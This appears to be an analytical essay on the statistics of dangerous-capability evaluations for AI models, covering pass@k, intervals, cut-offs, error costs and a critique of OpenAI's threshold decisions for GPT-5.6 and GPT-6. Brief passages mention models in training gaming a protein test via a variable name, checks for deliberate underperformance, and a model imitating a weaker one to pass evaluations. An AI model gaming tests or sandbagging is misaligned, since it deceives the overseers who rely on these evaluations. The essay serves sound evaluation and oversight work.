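Ten runs of each of the 40 hypothetical tasks typically give a pass@1 of 31.3% and a pass@10 of 59.3%. If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, the 95% intervals are about 20% to 43% for pass@1 and 44% to 75% for pass@10. The pass@1 interval is entirely below the 50% threshold, so a tester could rule out the capability for an attacker who gets one attempt. The pass@10 interval contains the threshold, so the same 400 runs can't rule the capability in or out for an attacker who gets ten attempts. A developer who chooses *k* after seeing both results can therefore choose whether to report the capability as ruled out.

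### Fixing the decision in advance

Each choice depends on the ones before it, so it helps to make them in order. For the hypothetical evaluation, a developer might write down the following before the first run:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A criminal group with ten attempts at each target could not break into half of all targets like these |
| Success rate and *k* | Pass@10, because the group can reset its copy of the target and try again |
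| Budget per run | $100 of tokens at current prices |
| Grader | A flag on the target machine; runs with cheating count as failures, and the report also gives the score with them as successes |
| Sample | 40 tasks, ten runs each |
| Cut-off and rule | 50%; a rule-out needs the upper end of the 95% interval to be lower |
| If the result is unclear | Safeguards apply while the testers add 40 more tasks, once |

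Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, insist that people agree on the threshold while they design the evaluation, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over finished results. In their example, a software developer at a power plant or similar site wants to attack it from inside, and a model meets the threshold if, 10% of the time, it can write code that spreads through the network and causes damage. This is clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result meets the threshold, but it doesn't specify how long each attempt may run. Gekker and colleagues deliberately leave the number of runs and the limit on messages to the wider risk assessment. Somebody still has to set both, because changing either can move a model across the 10% threshold.

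Fixing the cut-off early also stops a company from becoming more tolerant as a release date approaches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives this as the reason the EU code of practice requires predefined risk tiers. Outsiders can check this only if the company publishes the rule. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which a developer states what results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would overturn its conclusion, and whether it registered those conditions beforehand.

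### Comparing an interval with the cut-off

A score supports a rule-out if its whole interval is below the cut-off, and a rule-in if the whole interval is above it. If the cut-off falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive, and more runs of the same tasks may not change that. Even with unlimited runs of the 40 hypothetical tasks, the pass@10 interval would be 46% to 72%. The tester would need about 110 tasks with ten runs each before a typical interval was entirely above 50%.

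The rule for unsettled cases determines whether the developer risks more *missed triggers* or more *needless triggers*. The table gives approximate chances of each for the hypothetical model, with ten runs per task.

| Number of tasks | Needless trigger at *k* = 1, if safeguards apply unless the tester rules the capability out | Missed trigger at *k* = 10, if the estimate alone decides | Missed trigger at *k* = 10, if safeguards need a rule-in |
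|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 14% | 89% |
| 40 | 11% | 9% | 71% |
| 80 | 1% | 4% | 59% |
| 160 | 0% | 1% | 35% |

If safeguards apply unless the tester can rule the capability out, the chance of a missed trigger at *k* = 10 is below 1% in every row. However, a small evaluation often triggers safeguards needlessly, which gives the developer a reason to add more tasks. If safeguards apply only if the tester can rule the capability in, the developer has a reason to use fewer tasks, because a smaller and noisier evaluation makes a trigger less likely.

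Distance from the cut-off matters as much as the number of tasks. At *k* = 5 the model's true score is 51.5%, and a decision based on the estimate alone wrongly places it below the cut-off 42% of the time with 40 tasks and 34% of the time with 160. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that when factories approve a production process from a sample of parts, the chance of a wrong classification likewise peaks where the true value is close to the limit. A tester needs roughly 190 tasks to have an 80% chance of ruling the capability out for a model whose true pass@10 is ten points below the cut-off, and about 780 for a model five points below. Few dangerous-capability evaluations could be that large, so models near a threshold will usually end up in the unsettled category.

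Adding tasks doesn't correct a badly chosen *k*. If attackers have ten attempts but the tester measures pass@1, an evaluation with 40 tasks will wrongly rule out the capability about 89% of the time, and one with 80 tasks will do so more than 99% of the time.

### Putting a price on the two errors

The worse it is to miss a crossing than to trigger safeguards needlessly, the further below the cut-off an estimate should be before a developer rules out a crossing. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule for a factory, which applies directly here. If a miss is λ times as bad as a needless trigger, the developer should rule out a crossing only when the probability that the true score exceeds the cut-off is at most 1/(1 + λ).

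*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) converts this into a number of standard errors between the estimate and the limit:

| A miss costs as much as | Largest acceptable chance that the true score is above the cut-off | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 needless trigger | 50% | 0 standard errors |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 39 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 |

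A developer who only checks whether the estimate is below the cut-off treats a miss (ruling out a model that is actually above it) and a false alarm as equally bad. One who requires the upper end of a 95% interval to be below the cut-off treats a miss as 39 times worse. The hypothetical pass@1 is 3.2 standard errors below the cut-off, so the developer could still rule out a crossing even if a miss were about 1,500 times worse than a false alarm, though a bell curve is only a rough guide that far from its centre.

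These figures assume that the tester had no prior view of the model. Kaur takes a prior view into account by requiring the evidence to favour safety by λ times the prior odds that the model is dangerous. With even prior odds and a λ of 100, the evidence must favour safety by 100 to one. In Kaur's setting, a tester sends harmful requests and sees no harmful answer. Favouring a harm rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 by that margin takes 915 prompts, or 92,097 if both rates are a hundred times lower. If the previous model came close to the threshold and the prior odds that the new one is over it are four to one, the evidence must favour safety by 400 to one.

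Nobody can measure λ the way they measure a success rate, but if a developer writes down the value it chose, critics can dispute it. Using a convention such as 95% also implies a value of λ, but one that nobody may have considered.

### Where the cut-off comes from

A cut-off of 50% is meaningful only under the protocol for which it was set. If a developer chose it for pass@1 and later switches to pass@10, no formula can convert it, because pass@1 alone doesn't determine pass@10. The old cut-off came from a reference model's score, so the developer has to rerun that model under the new protocol. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in protocol changed the quantity being measured, and called for safety tests to report results at attempt budgets specified in advance.

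A score from human experts also depends on how many attempts and how much time they had. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%. If their failures were independent and every task were equally hard for them, at least one of three people would succeed 88% of the time. A cut-off based on these professionals could therefore be 51% if one person attempts each task, or up to 88% if three do.

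Some evaluations use the best human attempt as the standard. *PaperBench* (2025), in which AI agents reproduce published AI research, collected three human attempts at each of four papers and took the best as the expert score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose and interpret experiments, takes the best of at least two attempts per task. Its 24 experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the models. That is a fair match on resources, but comparing the best of several human attempts with one model run sets a high bar, which leads to more missed triggers.

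The time limit can change whether a model or human experts score higher. On *PaperBench*, OpenAI's o1 led the human experts early on, but they overtook it after 24 hours. A threshold based on what people did in a day would have classified the model differently from one based on a longer project. Today's agents keep working productively for much longer than o1 did, but the developer still has to choose the time limit, ideally based on how long the attacker in the threat model would have.

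An expert cut-off is itself an estimate. If the 19 scientists behind OpenAI's laboratory cut-off were a random sample, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile would run from the 12th-lowest of their scores to the highest. A careful comparison therefore includes an interval for the difference between the model's score and the experts' score.

### The argument over many attempts and large budgets

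In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for scoring at high *k* with generous budgets. They note that hackers can often retry freely and recognise a success, and that one success may earn enough to pay for many failures. They gave an open model extra compute equivalent to eight hours on one H100 chip, costing less than $36. Before this, the model solved 58% of 36 hacking exercises from a high-school competition with a single attempt at each. The best use of the extra compute raised its success rate to over 80%.

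The model did better when it rewrote its own instructions after each failure than when it simply retried, an advantage that pass@k does not measure. Wei and colleagues list published evaluations that allow from 3 to 30 attempts (*k*). They recommend raising both *k* and the number of turns until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has.

Another, weaker argument for a higher *k* is that it produces fewer misses, which may do more harm than false alarms. If misses are very harmful, that justifies a wider gap between the estimate and the cut-off, which the developer can state openly. Choosing a *k* that no attacker could reach has a similar effect, but the score then no longer describes what any attacker could achieve.

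Critics worry about needless triggers. For example, the hypothetical model crosses the 50% cut-off with five attempts, although it fails more than two-thirds of its individual runs. Whether this trigger is needless depends on what the cut-off represents. If it represents an outcome, such as breaking into half of these targets, the trigger is correct, because an attacker with five attempts achieves that outcome. If it came from a human expert's single-attempt score, the comparison is unfair, and the developer should recalibrate the cut-off.

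The objection about early saturation is harder to answer. If a successor model raised the success probability on the second group of tasks from 0.3 to 0.9, its pass@1 would rise from 31.3% to 46.3%, but its pass@100 would stay at 74.9%. A developer who tracked only pass@100 would miss this large gain in reliability. Kaur makes a related point about attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. If one procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, and another succeeds against 90% and 85%, a single failure of the first is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second. Similarly, if nearly every model scores high at *k* = 100, the score no longer distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones.

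Using harder tasks and reporting pass@1 alongside the high-*k* score both restore some of that separation. Kaur also suggests running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, as a *positive control*. If the procedure rarely detects the capability in that model, a negative result on a new model is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

The remaining objection concerns attackers who can't tell when an attempt has succeeded or can't risk a failed one. Wei and colleagues largely accept it, since they set *k* to 1 for targets that lock accounts or block an intruder after failed attempts. Against those targets, an attacker uses spare compute to improve the agent beforehand. A developer worried about both kinds of attacker therefore needs a separate score and cut-off for each.

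### How large a safety margin to leave

The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and the outcome of runs, but not for what users may discover after release. The EU's code of practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a safety margin that also allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, incomplete elicitation, the track record of similar assessments, and the failure of safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

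A developer can size the safety margin by measuring how much scores have risen with more effort. If a little extra compute can raise a success rate by 40%, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a developer with a 50% cut-off would want the upper end of the interval to be below about 36%. The hypothetical pass@1 score would fail this test because the upper end of its interval is 43%. The 40% figure is only an illustration, since it comes from one older model. Part of the gain also came from allowing retries, so applying it in full to a score that already assumes many attempts would count the benefit of retries twice.

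Margins are easiest to check when the developer applies them in one place. A developer might instead lower the cut-off, raise *k*, count refusals as successes and add a margin for elicitation. Each step may be reasonable, but together they make it hard to tell how cautious the result is.

The code also lets a developer skip outside testing, among other things, if a model is no more capable than one already judged safe. The two models' benchmark scores must match within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must again leave a wide safety margin. Noise could make the matching requirement too easy to satisfy. With 40 tasks like the hypothetical ones, two pass@1 scores from separate sets of tasks would have to differ by about 16 points before the difference was statistically significant, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The developer should instead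 decide how large an increase would be harmless and show that the upper end of the interval for the difference is below that size. Running both models on the same tasks narrows that interval.

### Combining several evaluations

Developers rarely rely on one evaluation, so they need a rule for mixed results. Suppose a developer has four independent evaluations, each with a 10% chance of crossing its cut-off when the model is safe and an 80% chance when it is dangerous.

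| Safeguards apply if | Needless trigger | Missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| At least one evaluation crosses | 34.4% | 0.2% |
| At least two cross | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| At least three cross | 0.4% | 18.1% |
| All four cross | 0.0% | 59.0% |

Requiring two crossings makes both errors less likely than relying on any single evaluation, which would have a 10% chance of a needless trigger and a 20% chance of a miss. This improvement depends on the evaluations' errors being independent. If all four evaluations use the same agent software and it breaks, they will all miss the danger. If the evaluations always agree, the developer learns no more from four than from one.

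Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between evaluations, so that a lucky or unlucky result on one shows up as a disagreement with another. Counting how many tests cross the threshold makes sense when overlapping tests measure a single ability. When the tests measure different abilities, the rule should reflect how an attack works. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply probabilities for stages that must all succeed, but for initial access they calculate the chance that at least one route works, such as a deceptive email or a software flaw. A model that excels at deceptive emails but fails at finding flaws can still get in, yet a rule that required both tests to cross the threshold would classify it as safe.

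### Testing until the result is clear

A tester whose interval contains the cut-off will want to add tasks and check again. But ordinary intervals are valid only for a single check at a planned sample size, and each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. If a model's true score is exactly at the cut-off, a single check has a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that the score is below it. That chance rises to about 10% if the tester checks after each of ten equal batches of tasks and stops as soon as the interval's upper end drops below the cut-off. Testing several versions of a model and releasing whichever one passes has the same flaw. If five versions are all exactly at the cut-off and are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%.

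Statisticians deal with this through *confidence sequences*, which are intervals wide enough to hold at every look simultaneously. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) combines one with an explicit stopping rule: keep sampling until the whole interval is on one side of the limit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. After *n* observations, the half-width is

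√[ln(2/*δₙ*) / (2*n*)], where *δₙ* = 6*δ*/(π²*n*²)

and *δ* is the total chance of error the tester will accept. The allowances *δₙ* add up to *δ*, however long the testing continues. The guarantee is expensive. If each task counts as one observation and *δ* is 5%, the half-width after 40 tasks is 38 points, compared with 15 for the ordinary pass@10 interval. Ruling the hypothetical model out on pass@1 would take about 210 tasks. Tighter constructions exist, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions from earlier results to choose which question to ask next while keeping the guarantee.

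A safety tester seldom needs to check the score after every task. With two planned checks, the tester can split the permitted error rate equally between them, so that each interval extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This makes the intervals only 14% wider. The plan also has to specify what happens if the second check is inconclusive, or testing may continue until somebody gets the answer they want.

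### Thresholds on curves and costs

With a fixed *k*, the developer has to assume one kind of attacker. The developer could instead publish the success curve and base the threshold on how many attempts the model needs to reach a given success rate. The hypothetical model reaches 50% at five attempts, so it would be above the threshold for a group that can make ten attempts and below it for one that can make only three. The same approach works with a token budget or with METR's time horizon, where the threshold would be a task length. It also delays saturation, as long as the evaluation includes tasks hard enough to extend the curve.

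A curve shows more than a single score, but the point where it crosses the threshold is still difficult to measure. With 40 tasks and ten runs each, the interval for pass@k contains 50% at both *k* = 2 and *k* = 10, so the data don't show whether the model needs two attempts or more than ten to reach 50%.

A threshold on expected cost per success combines attempts, compute and price in one measure. At $4 per run, half the hypothetical tasks cost less than $14 per success, and another quarter cost $80. If the policy requires safeguards once an attacker can expect to solve half the tasks for under $100 each, this model triggers them, although its pass@1 is only 31.3%. Such a threshold is a better measure of the risk from profit-seeking criminals than from attackers limited by time or the risk of discovery. Falling prices also lower the cost per success, so a model could cross the threshold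 long after release without any change in its abilities. The danger would really have increased, but a company that had published the weights could do nothing about it.

Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. A thousand attempts with a 1% success rate do as much expected damage as 20 attempts with a 50% rate. A score measures only one of the three factors. They also multiply the result by a factor for how widely the model is available, which is higher for open weights than for a model restricted to approved users, so the same score can justify different decisions for different releases.

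Expected harm would give companies a common unit, which they currently lack. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by additional harm and OpenAI defines its High level by what the model can do, so a model could reach one without reaching the other. But the inputs for calculating expected harm are hard to find. The paper's cyber estimates rest on assumed values offered as illustrations, and for biology Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any figure. If the success rate is a pass@10, the number of attempts in the formula also has to be the number of ten-attempt campaigns, because using individual attempts would count retries twice.

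For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold based on whether a model breaks the established trend in AI progress, not on harm. Because the inputs are so uncertain, cost and harm estimates seem more useful for choosing a *k*, a budget and a cut-off than for replacing the score.

### What more sampling cannot repair

Every interval so far applies only to tasks like those in the evaluation. If an attacker would attempt different tasks, a larger sample makes the score more precise but no more relevant to the attack. Gekker and colleagues cite a student hacking competition that several groups have used to test models. One of its challenges is a maze that a standard search algorithm can solve, so solving it is little evidence that a model can attack a network. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the requests resembled one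 another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, so the requests might still resemble what real attackers send. But without evidence linking the test to real attacks, even a perfect score does not put a limit on the danger outside the test.

More runs don't make up for a poor setup. The EU code requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. If a developer falls short, more runs only give it a more precise estimate of what its own setup can elicit. The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested both with and without safeguards. Even a thousand refusals from a model with safeguards don't show what it could do for someone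 who removed them.

No number of runs can expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. Mahran (2026) therefore concludes in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that ruling out a capability from behaviour alone requires assuming that the model is cooperating.

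## Judging a published threshold decision

In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. It published a safety report, called a system card, for each model. An outsider can redo part of the arithmetic by recovering the settings behind each score, then check whether the result supports OpenAI's conclusion. The biology results are the easiest to check first because OpenAI gives both the scores and the cut-offs.

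### Four biology scores

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High in biology because scores on three of its four tests were above the cut-offs. The table adds an approximate 95% interval to each score, assuming that OpenAI ran every question once and that the questions were independent. Averaging several runs would narrow the intervals somewhat.

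| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Best GPT-5.6 score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | 50–61% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | 34–53% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as successes) | 75–93% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | 40–56% |

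Only the virology result is far above its cut-off. The interval for tacit knowledge contains the cut-off, and the score also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 protocols, and a model that understands a protocol is likely to do well on all three. If models always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 52 independent observations, and the interval would widen to 34–62%, which includes the cut-off.

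GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the last two tests, so OpenAI suspects that these tests have saturated, though it says the differences could be noise. Saturation would be odd for a test on which the best new model still gets more than half the answers wrong. If scores have stopped rising at about 50%, the questions that models still miss may have faulty answer keys, and someone should read those questions to check.

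This leaves the decision rule unclear, though it doesn't undermine the High rating, which OpenAI describes as a precaution. In September, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra. Sol exceeded only two of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI also rated it High. Neither report gives the minimum number of cut-offs a model must exceed to be rated High.

GPT-6 Sol came very close to a third. It scored 79.2% on tacit knowledge, or 47.5 questions out of 60, and the cut-off is 48. OpenAI lists the success rate for this test as cons@32, which normally means that the testers took the model's most common answer out of 32. That suits the cut-off, because the human figure of 80% is also a consensus score, the one the experts would get if the group gave its most common answer to each question. A pass@1 score would have compared one attempt by the model with the group's pooled answers.

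### Four attempts at a protein test

All three July tests for the Critical level in biology came out below their cut-offs. For one of them, the protein-binding test, OpenAI compares a pass@4 score with a 30% cut-off meant for single steps. The model has to find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, without being told that exactly one does. A model exactly at the cut-off could have a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 8.5%, if all the tasks are equally hard for it, to 30%, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

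Scoring four attempts could also have caused a false alarm. A model that knew there was exactly one right answer could pick a candidate at random and be right 20% of the time. Four independent guesses would include the right answer 59% of the time, almost twice the cut-off, without any knowledge of proteins. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that some versions of the model still in training had inferred the number of right answers from the name of a variable in the test environment. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

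Sol scored 7.6%, so it clearly did not benefit from such guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and Astra later scored zero. Random picks would score far higher, so these models were probably naming several candidates or none. The test may have measured how they handled not knowing the number of answers more than what they knew about binding. If so, a score near zero is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

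The newer tests in the Astra report are better evidence. OpenAI ran three of them on both the standard model and a version trained not to refuse, then compared whichever score was closer to the cut-off against it. On predicting how mutations change a human protein, the two versions scored 0.40 and 0.35 against a cut-off of 0.60. On predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45 against 0.75. The gaps to the cut-offs are several times larger than the differences between the versions, so noise is unlikely to have decided the outcome. The cut-offs, which OpenAI itself calls preliminary, are the weaker part of the argument.

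### Hacking challenges that an earlier model failed

For the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI tested Sol on 63 public capture-the-flag challenges, and Sol scored 96.7%. A single run of each challenge could not give that score, since 61 successes would be 96.8% and 60 would be 95.2%. A plain average over repeated runs could give it only with at least ten runs of each challenge. Alternatively, OpenAI may have run fewer than 63 challenges, since 58 successes out of 60 is 96.7%. OpenAI's text includes neither the number of runs nor *k*.

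The missing *k* matters because OpenAI has used a large *k* before. In its 2024 and 2025 reports on the o1 and o3 models, OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model found the flag in any of 12 attempts. The hypothetical model with 40 tasks has a pass@12 of 61.1% and a pass@1 of 31.3%, so a reader who compared an old pass@12 with a new pass@1 could miss a large improvement.

OpenAI chose the 63 challenges because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them even with high compute. This keeps the test from being too easy, but it makes comparisons with GPT-5.3-Codex unfair. Suppose the testers ran that model ten times on each candidate challenge and kept the challenges it solved at most once. A challenge it solves 30% of the time would have a 15% chance of being kept through bad luck, and the model would still solve it 30% of the time on average in new runs. Part of a newer model's apparent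 lead over GPT-5.3-Codex's original results would therefore disappear if the testers ran GPT-5.3-Codex again.

This selection does not undermine the High rating. Sol solved nearly all of a set that OpenAI had picked for its difficulty, which is strong evidence that it has the skills the set measures. The same score is no evidence either way about the Critical level, because the test has almost no harder challenges left for a stronger model to solve.

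CVE-Bench, the other test for the High level, covers web applications. OpenAI scored it by pass@1 over three runs to measure consistency, but ran only 34 of its 40 challenges because of technical problems. The missing six could change a score by up to 15 points. For example, a score of 80% on the 34 could mean anything from 68% to 83% on the full set. The omission would matter little if the six were typical, and OpenAI could show whether they were by listing them.

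### Ruling out the Critical level for Sol

OpenAI ruled out Critical mainly on the basis of a test called VulnLMP. It gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, along with software that could keep many lines of investigation going for days. A crash counted only as a lead. To get credit for a real attack, Sol needed reproducible evidence that a separate verifier confirmed. Sol found plausible memory flaws and sometimes gained controlled access to a program's memory or influence over what the program did next, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI attributes this to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, rather than a search that was too narrow.

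The design is suited to ruling out a capability because the targets were real, the budget was large, and the testers supervised and redirected the campaigns, which probably helped the model. But the report doesn't give the number of targets, independent campaigns or tokens, so a reader can't judge how strong the evidence from a result with no successes is. If ten independent campaigns against similar targets had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with 3% after 100 failures. The conclusion also covers only programs in their standard configurations.

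OpenAI extended the rule-out to Terra and Luna without running the test on them, because they had scored lower than Sol on easier tests such as the hacking challenges. That is reasonable when the easier and harder tests rank models in the same order. In September it used a similar argument to skip the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model of the new family, which had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests. This is a larger extrapolation, because the High tests involve troubleshooting laboratory work, while the Critical tests involve making predictions useful for designing proteins and viruses, and a model could be weaker at the first and stronger at the second.

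### The grounds for Astra's Critical rating

A model meets OpenAI's standard for Critical in cybersecurity if it can build attacks on many hardened systems unaided or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. No benchmark score corresponds to either condition. In the July report, OpenAI labelled ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro as informational, with no threshold attached. In September all three counted towards the assessment of Astra, but the text still gives no score that would have triggered the rating.

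The most direct evidence came from tests that OpenAI's own security experts supervised. OpenAI gave Astra an initial goal, the target's source code and working copies of it, ordinary research tools, internet access and up to 64 subagents (copies of a model that work on parts of a job). The experts could stop the model for safety and check its results, but they could not offer ideas or steer its research.

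| Target | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, in a version that lacked some of the usual protections | Ran its own code outside the browser's sandbox | 29 hours |
| The same browser, official stable release | Adapted the attack successfully | A further 12 hours |
| Hardened operating-system kernel | Turned limited access to the machine into full control | Within 12 hours |

For a rule-in, a few successes like these are stronger evidence than a high benchmark score. They involved real software and previously unknown flaws, so Astra could not have remembered the answers. The experts also found that the first browser success was against a weakened version of the browser, which an automatic grader might have missed.

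Some gaps remain between the evidence and the definition. The first condition refers to many hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successes against two. OpenAI mentions several supervised tests but not how many failed, and it gives hours without token counts or costs, so outsiders can't estimate the expected cost per success. The experts also gave the model a little direction by telling it to move on to the official browser release. Irregular, whose tests OpenAI summarises, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but its hardest category contained only seven challenges, and seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

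These gaps would matter if OpenAI had used the same results to argue that Astra was safe. Here they concern how far the model is above or below a verbal definition, and the browser attack alone is enough to defeat a rule-out. OpenAI's rule-out failed in August, and the rule-in followed weeks later.

It is harder to tell how much of the change since July came from the model. OpenAI retired VulnLMP before publishing the Astra results, and it does not describe a supervised browser test of GPT-5.6 Sol under Astra's conditions. Running Sol with the same 64 subagents for the same time would have shown whether it had been safely below the threshold or merely tested less effectively. Other comparisons do suggest that the change came from the model. On Sandbox Bench, for instance, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

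### A different standard for GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI concluded from automated tests that GPT-6 Sol stayed below Critical. On browser-engine flaws disclosed too recently for the models to have seen in training, it reports a success rate of 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol and 31.5% for Astra. But it was the supervised test that put Astra at Critical, and OpenAI doesn't describe giving that test to GPT-6 Sol. A model that fails most short benchmark tasks might do better with days of work and dozens of subagents.

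The company also argues that GPT-6 Sol is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already placed below Critical. Whether that is true depends on the budget:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol, best score | GPT-5.6 Sol, best score | At similar token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 22.1% | 30.3% | GPT-6 Sol is ahead |
| SEC-bench Pro | 66.3% | 79.1% | About equal |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached its higher scores by using more tokens. To support its conclusion that GPT-6 Sol is below the threshold, OpenAI would have to show that the model's failed runs ended because it had no other approaches to try, and not because a setting such as a token limit stopped them.

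### 32 bugs out of 41

The report's assessment of AI self-improvement shows that a precise-looking score may settle little. One test gives the model real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which it places below its indicative threshold for High.

The figure equals 32 of the set's 41 tasks. If OpenAI ran each task once, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 91%. The score could also be an average over several runs of each task. More runs per task would narrow the interval only if Astra's result on a given bug varies from run to run.

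Whether the result supports a rule-out depends on the cut-off, but the report's text gives neither the cut-off nor the number of runs. A cut-off of 95% would leave Astra clearly below. A cut-off of 85% would fall inside the interval, so the test would be inconclusive. At 80%, one more solved bug would have put Astra over. The main text puts Astra below the threshold for High, but an appendix added later in September describes the same result as below the threshold for Critical. The second claim is much weaker, because a model below Critical may still be High. The appendix may contain a slip, and readers could check this if they had the cut-off.

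Four other tests accompanied this one, including one on writing fast code for OpenAI's chips and one on training a small language model quickly. OpenAI calls Astra's results on the chip test strong and points out that the training test is too small to show whether a model could run a full-scale training project. This is a fair argument about what the tests measure, but it also means that the decision depended on how OpenAI's staff weighed the tests, and another group could have weighed them differently.

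OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in AI self-improvement within eleven weeks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that it is the first model the company has released externally to reach that level. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra was close enough to High in September for the missing cut-off to matter, though it doesn't prove that the earlier model had already reached it. OpenAI now divides its self-improvement tests into an initial stage, which includes the debugging test, and a secondary stage.

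### How far judgement has replaced numbers

OpenAI now uses numbers differently in each area. Biology has explicit cut-offs, most of them based on human experts or surveys of experts. For cybersecurity at the Critical level, a committee weighs benchmark scores and expert demonstrations together. The headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reflect this difference. They describe evaluations as "used to assess" the levels in biology and self-improvement, but as "used to inform the assessment" of Critical cybersecurity. The system card also separates both groups from tests that are only informational, which helps readers see which results could have changed a decision.

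Anthropic's process has drawn similar criticism. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, published in February, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under the third of its safety levels but argued that the decision process was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for a later model. One test of whether the model could choose the best moments for harmful actions had failed to bring out its full ability, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made it less confident in the result.

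The same review describes a check that other developers could copy. Anthropic had a model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. If such a sample contained no cases, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, at least for behaviour that the checking model can recognise. But the sample mixed several versions of the tested model, so the upper limit for the released version alone would be higher.

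Expert judgement can be at least as good as a numerical trigger. For example, it let OpenAI act on a browser attack that no benchmark covered. But a judgement is harder for an outsider to check than a number against a cut-off, because the outsider needs the reasons for it, the evidence against it and some idea of what result would have changed it.

### Comparing one report with the next

Readers often compare a new model's score with the one in the previous report. Between July and September, OpenAI changed several tests while keeping their names:

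| Test | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Share of 16 steps achieved across five attempts | Full credit if any of the five attempts runs code of the model's choice |
| ExploitGym | Limits of two and six hours | No time limit, but a token limit; no internet access |
| SEC-bench Pro | Public grader | A second agent also checks the cause of the crash |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions | 322 questions |
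| Virus-shell packaging | 1,000 sequences to predict | 1,100 sequences to predict |

Most of these changes are improvements, and OpenAI discloses that the new ExploitBench scoring raises scores slightly. Scores are safe to compare only within the same report, and only if OpenAI reran the older model under the new rules.

Even a single model's score can change substantially between reports. On FrontierCyber, a test by Irregular with real software and devices, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in the July report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the September report. Comparing Astra's September result with Sol's July result would therefore overstate the progress between the two models.

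### What outside testers add

Results from outside testers are most useful when they include counts. AISI ran Sol ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. OpenAI reports that Sol completed the attack seven times, compared with two out of ten for GPT-5.5. Readers can calculate from these counts that Sol's true success rate is probably between 35% and 93%. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the claim that Sol is better also needs support from other tests, which it has. AISI limited its conclusion to small company networks with weak defences where the attacker is already inside.

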